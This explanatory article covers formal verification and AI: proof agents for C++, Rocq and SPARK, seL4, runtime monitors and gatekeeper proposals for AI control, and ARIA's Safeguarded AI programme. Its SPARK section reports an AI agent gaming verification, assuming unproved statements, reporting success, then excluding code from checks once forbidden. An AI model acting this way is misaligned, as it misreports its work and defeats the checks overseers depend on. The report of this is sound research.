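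Their method replaces exact numbers with intervals. For example, suppose one wants to prove that x × (1 − x) never exceeds 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1. Both factors are between 0 and 1, so the product is too, but this doesn't rule out a value above 0.6. Trying actual numbers gives nothing higher than 0.25, so the bound may be too high only because the calculation is rough. One then splits the range in half. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the other factor is between 0.5 and 1, so the product is at most 0.5. The same is true of the other half, which completes the proof for every x.

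A solver checks the network using finer and finer intervals until it proves the limit, finds a real violation or runs out of resources. Tacchella said that this does not reveal what reasoning the individual neurons do. The user also has to decide which limits would make the network safe.

He did not expect this kind of analysis to be enough for a highly autonomous robot, because most of the situations it would face are hard to describe in advance and the calculations would become too large. He proposed adding small monitoring programs that check certain safety conditions while the robot is running.

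Gerwin Klein, who had led the verification of seL4, made a similar proposal in an interview that MIRI (2014) published in February. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, compared with a few million in Linux, and his team had designed it with the proof in mind. Klein thought it unlikely that anyone would verify a comparable program that had not been designed this way. He called such attempts "post-mortem verification" and considered them expensive and also undesirable, because by then it is too late to fix serious design problems. Beringer, by contrast, had recommended existing open-source libraries as case studies. His team's experience with HMAC partly supports Klein, since the team chose an old, simpler version of OpenSSL and then simplified its code further.

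Klein told MIRI that abstraction could make it possible to verify larger systems. His team first proved that seL4's code matched a simpler description of the kernel, and years later used that description to prove security properties without looking at the C code again. Proving integrity, which concerns unauthorised changes to data, took a twentieth of the effort of the original proof.

When Muehlhauser asked about highly autonomous systems, Klein recommended using two controllers. For example, a complex controller flies a drone while a simple one, which engineers can verify, checks whether the drone is within safe limits. If it is not, the simple controller takes over and lands the drone or flies it home. Engineers do not have to predict what the complex controller will do, but they need a precise definition of "safe" and a safe fallback. Klein called this a good first step that would not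 work for everything.

He also discussed systems that reason for themselves, which he then thought were closer to science fiction than reality. He said people could still make such a system safe by showing that its reasoning was sound and exploring what it might conclude in the situations it was likely to meet. But if its behaviour were truly unexpected, he said, nobody could verify it, and people would have to deal with it more as they would with another person than with a machine.

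## AI agents that write proofs, and proofs about AI systems

Beringer now uses AI to verify software, which is a different problem from proving an AI system safe. People know what ordinary software should do, so an agent can look for a proof that it does. For an AI system, it is often unclear what the theorem should be. Proof agents improved very quickly in 2026, but this helps with AI safety only where someone can write a specification.

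### How SkyLabs AI uses agents

On 12 May 2026, Beringer and five colleagues from SkyLabs AI spoke about BRiCk at the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference in Annapolis. BRiCk is a program logic for C++ in Rocq that takes some of its ideas from CompCert and VST and, like the rebuilt VST, uses Iris. A tool called cpp2v copies the syntax tree of a C++ program into Rocq, much as clightgen does for C. CompCert does not compile C++, so the compiler stays in the trusted computing base.

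BRiCk can handle programs with several threads. One example in the talk is a mutex, a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. Under its specification, a thread gains ownership of the protected memory when it takes the lock and gives up that ownership when it releases the lock.

Fixed automation does the routine parts of a proof, such as straight-line code, function calls and many array accesses. Users can extend it with hints, which are lemmas that it applies automatically. In one case, hints cut a proof from 600 tokens to 83. But the automation cannot find every loop invariant, and no algorithm could. Beringer and colleagues therefore have it query a language model, which they call an oracle, for an invariant. The automation then tries to complete the proof with the result.

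In the talk's example, the first suggestion failed with the message "Need to show i = n". A loop like the one in `sumarray` shows how this can happen. Suppose the suggested invariant is that `s` is the sum of the first `i` elements. This is true on every pass, but too weak to prove the postcondition, which is about the first `n` elements. When the loop stops, `i < n` is false, so `i` is at least `n`, but the invariant doesn't rule out `i` being larger than `n`. Adding `i ≤ n` to the invariant solves the problem, because `i` must then equal `n` when the loop stops.

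A model given only the original question may repeat its mistake. The SkyLabs team therefore included the failed attempt and the error in the next call, and the model returned a refined invariant. They then let an agent run a whole proof. In their example, the agent starts the automation, tries an invariant, goes back two steps, tries again and finishes. This uses more tokens, but the agent can decide what to look up and when to backtrack.

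Beringer, Haag and colleagues (2026) write in the talk's abstract, *Neurosymbolic C++ Verification in Rocq*, that the combination "enables scalable reasoning for real-world programs". The slides give no success rates, so they do not show how often it works. The team first wants agents to fill in the proofs, which are "well grounded" because Rocq accepts or rejects them, while people concentrate on specifications, which are "more subjective". They expect agents to eventually write specifications too.

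### Measured results

In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called AutoRocq, which ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. They extracted 641 lemmas from C programs in SV-COMP, a set of standard problems for verification tools, and AutoRocq proved 198 of them (31%). It also proved 12 of 60 lemmas about Linux kernel code, or 18 when it could call automatic provers.

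One SV-COMP lemma amounts to showing that a whole number between −9 and 10 whose square is at least 100 must be 10. AutoRocq tried 59 proof steps, 48 of which failed, and finished in under three minutes, while a human expert took 20 minutes.

Newer models do far better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to prove them again. Their system, Aria, checked each attempt in Rocq and returned any error along with the open goal. The model proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt.

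The original proofs are public, so the model might have seen them in training. The researchers found that, apart from trivial cases, its proofs differed from the originals. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, another proof assistant, although Rocq versions of that material existed. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence against memorisation. Its agent proved over 90% of the theorems the researchers tried from a project published after the model's release.

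In these tests, people had already chosen the definitions and divided the work into lemmas. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) left more to the agents, giving them specifications for 43 multi-module projects and asking for both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent. On the unsolved projects, agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the library of shared lemmas they needed.

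The closest test of Beringer's own toolchain used liblzma, the compression library behind the xz tools. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to prove 22 decoder functions memory-safe and partially correct. The largest function has 338 lines of C. Its proof has 183,268 lines and took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. That is more than 540 lines of proof for each line of C, compared with 21 for Beringer's HMAC proof. Macros that expand into much more code account for part of the difference, and agents also repeated long arguments word for word. Rocq can take hours to check a single file.

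People approved every specification. An agent once could not complete a step because the loop invariant allowed a combination of states that the program never reaches. The project's rules did not allow agents to change the invariant, so it stopped, explained the problem and proposed a stronger one. A person approved the change, and agents then proved the new condition at the nine places that needed it.

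The work also exposed undefined behaviour in liblzma, which adds zero to a null pointer when it receives no input in one mode. The precondition of the theorem about the largest function excludes that case. The theorem is about a rewritten copy of the code, because VST does not support some of the original's control flow. Applying it to the published library would require showing that the two versions are equivalent. Even then, the theorem would not have stopped the xz back door of 2024, because the attacker exploited the release and build process, not a memory error.

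### Mistakes that proofs missed

Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet tried a more automatic approach. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), he reports that AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada. The verifier proved 49,280 statements about the code. These established functional correctness for some basic cryptography, such as hash functions, but for all the network protocols and post-quantum schemes they showed only that the code had no run-time errors, such as overflow.

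Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying by hand. The estimate is based on one comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's time.

At least two serious mistakes passed every proof. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes, and the agent's code encoded messages correctly only for the smallest. Standard test data for the larger sizes revealed the error. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, each session key is the hash of four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. No specification in the project stated the correct encoding or order, so the proofs could not detect either mistake.

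When the agent could not prove some statements, it also cheated by inserting a command that makes the prover assume them, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from verification. Some exclusions are legitimate, so he could not ban them all and relied on human review. Even with a reliable kernel, an agent can get around verification by changing what it has to prove. Aria's developers closed similar loopholes by automatically rejecting unfinished proofs, new axioms and altered lemmas.

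A third account comes from Category Labs, a company that uses BRiCk and develops the blockchain Monad. Monad accepts transactions before it has finished executing earlier ones, so it needs a guarantee that the sender of an accepted transaction can still pay the fee. The company proved this for a mathematical model in 2025 and found a design error while doing so. The design protected only the sender's balance, although a transaction could also empty someone else's account.

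Later, a computer on Monad's test network crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee. The formal model was correct, but the C++ code, which nobody had yet verified against it, did not match. Category Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed this bug when reviewing the code. When given a formal specification, Claude first produced a false proof sketch and found the bug only when asked for a counterexample. The company now asks for counterexamples before proofs, because agents can spend days trying to prove something false. Category Labs is reporting on its own product and says it ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

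*SWE-Proof* (2026) provides broader evidence on specifications, from 500 coding tasks in one benchmark and the Python tasks in another. Hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught. Agents solved many more tasks when they had a correct specification, but gained nothing from writing their own specifications, because those left out some of the required behaviour. This fits the SkyLabs team's view that specifications are the harder part to automate.

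### Specifying what an AI should do

A specification for `sumarray` is possible because mathematics defines a sum independently of the C code. Nobody has a comparable definition of good conduct for a language model. To prove that a model never gives harmful advice, one would need a formula that separates harmful from harmless replies in every possible conversation. The model's weights define exactly what it computes, but a proof would also need a description of what it ought to compute. Muehlhauser called writing such a description an especially hard problem in 2013.

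Neural networks with narrower jobs are easier to specify. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann discusses a network that controls a power grid. Engineers can define stability in terms of quantities they measure. They may then be able to prove the grid is stable with a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the grid's state that keeps falling as the grid settles. For example, if a controller halves an error x at each step, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the error cannot grow. For a complicated system, an AI can search for a suitable function and a small program can check it. The conclusion still depends on how well the mathematical model describes the real grid.

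The software around a language model can also have an ordinary specification. Suppose an AI agent can pay bills only through a small program that requires a person's approval for payments above £100. Developers could prove that this program never forwards a larger payment without approval. They could do this without understanding the agent's reasoning, because the theorem is about the program. The proof would not show that the approved payments are sensible, that the agent has not deceived the person approving them, or that it has no other way to move money.

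### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to use proofs much more widely. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI beneficial without harm. In the plan that followed, a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world would let through only what it could verify. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro also argues for a form of proof-carrying code in which an untrusted AI supplies proofs with its designs as well as its programs.

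Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, points out that few people use formal methods even for ordinary software, which suggests serious obstacles. Omohundro accepts this as evidence, but expects AI to make proofs easy to produce and developers to design systems for verification from the start. The results from 2026 support his prediction about proofs, but they do not show that specifications have become easier to write.

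Dickson also objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof about the physical world would have little to build on. Omohundro replies that known physical laws cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have precise models for their own fields. Dickson's argument is more convincing. Even if the basic laws are complete, nobody can calculate from them how a drug will affect a patient. Engineers' models are approximations that work for particular purposes, with measurements filling the gaps, so a proof that relies on one is only as reliable as the model.

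Proving that a program won't harm other systems is also difficult. A program can meet its specification and still send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in another server. To rule this out, a specification would have to describe that server and every other system the program might affect. Ruling out biological harm from a piece of synthetic DNA would be harder still.

Omohundro proposes concentrating on defence. He wants to prove that important software has no security holes, that hardware does not leak secret keys, and that AI systems cannot get around limits on their computing power. Defenders design these systems themselves, so the properties are much easier to specify. But a dangerous AI could act outside the protected systems. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and his long-term solution requires every AI to run on proven infrastructure. Proofs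 alone cannot bring that about, since governments and companies would have to agree to it.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple's proposal became Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder unrelated to the Aria proof system. The programme began in 2024 and originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

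AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into verification tools. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. He also thought AI companies could use the tools to train models, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests.

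ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but this assumption proved wrong. Dalrymple became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

In her May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and has invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them. This brings it closer to the work VST and BRiCk were built for, although it still funds research on physical systems and neural networks. Ammann also expects that as agents take over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so the programme is developing ways for people to check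 these. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
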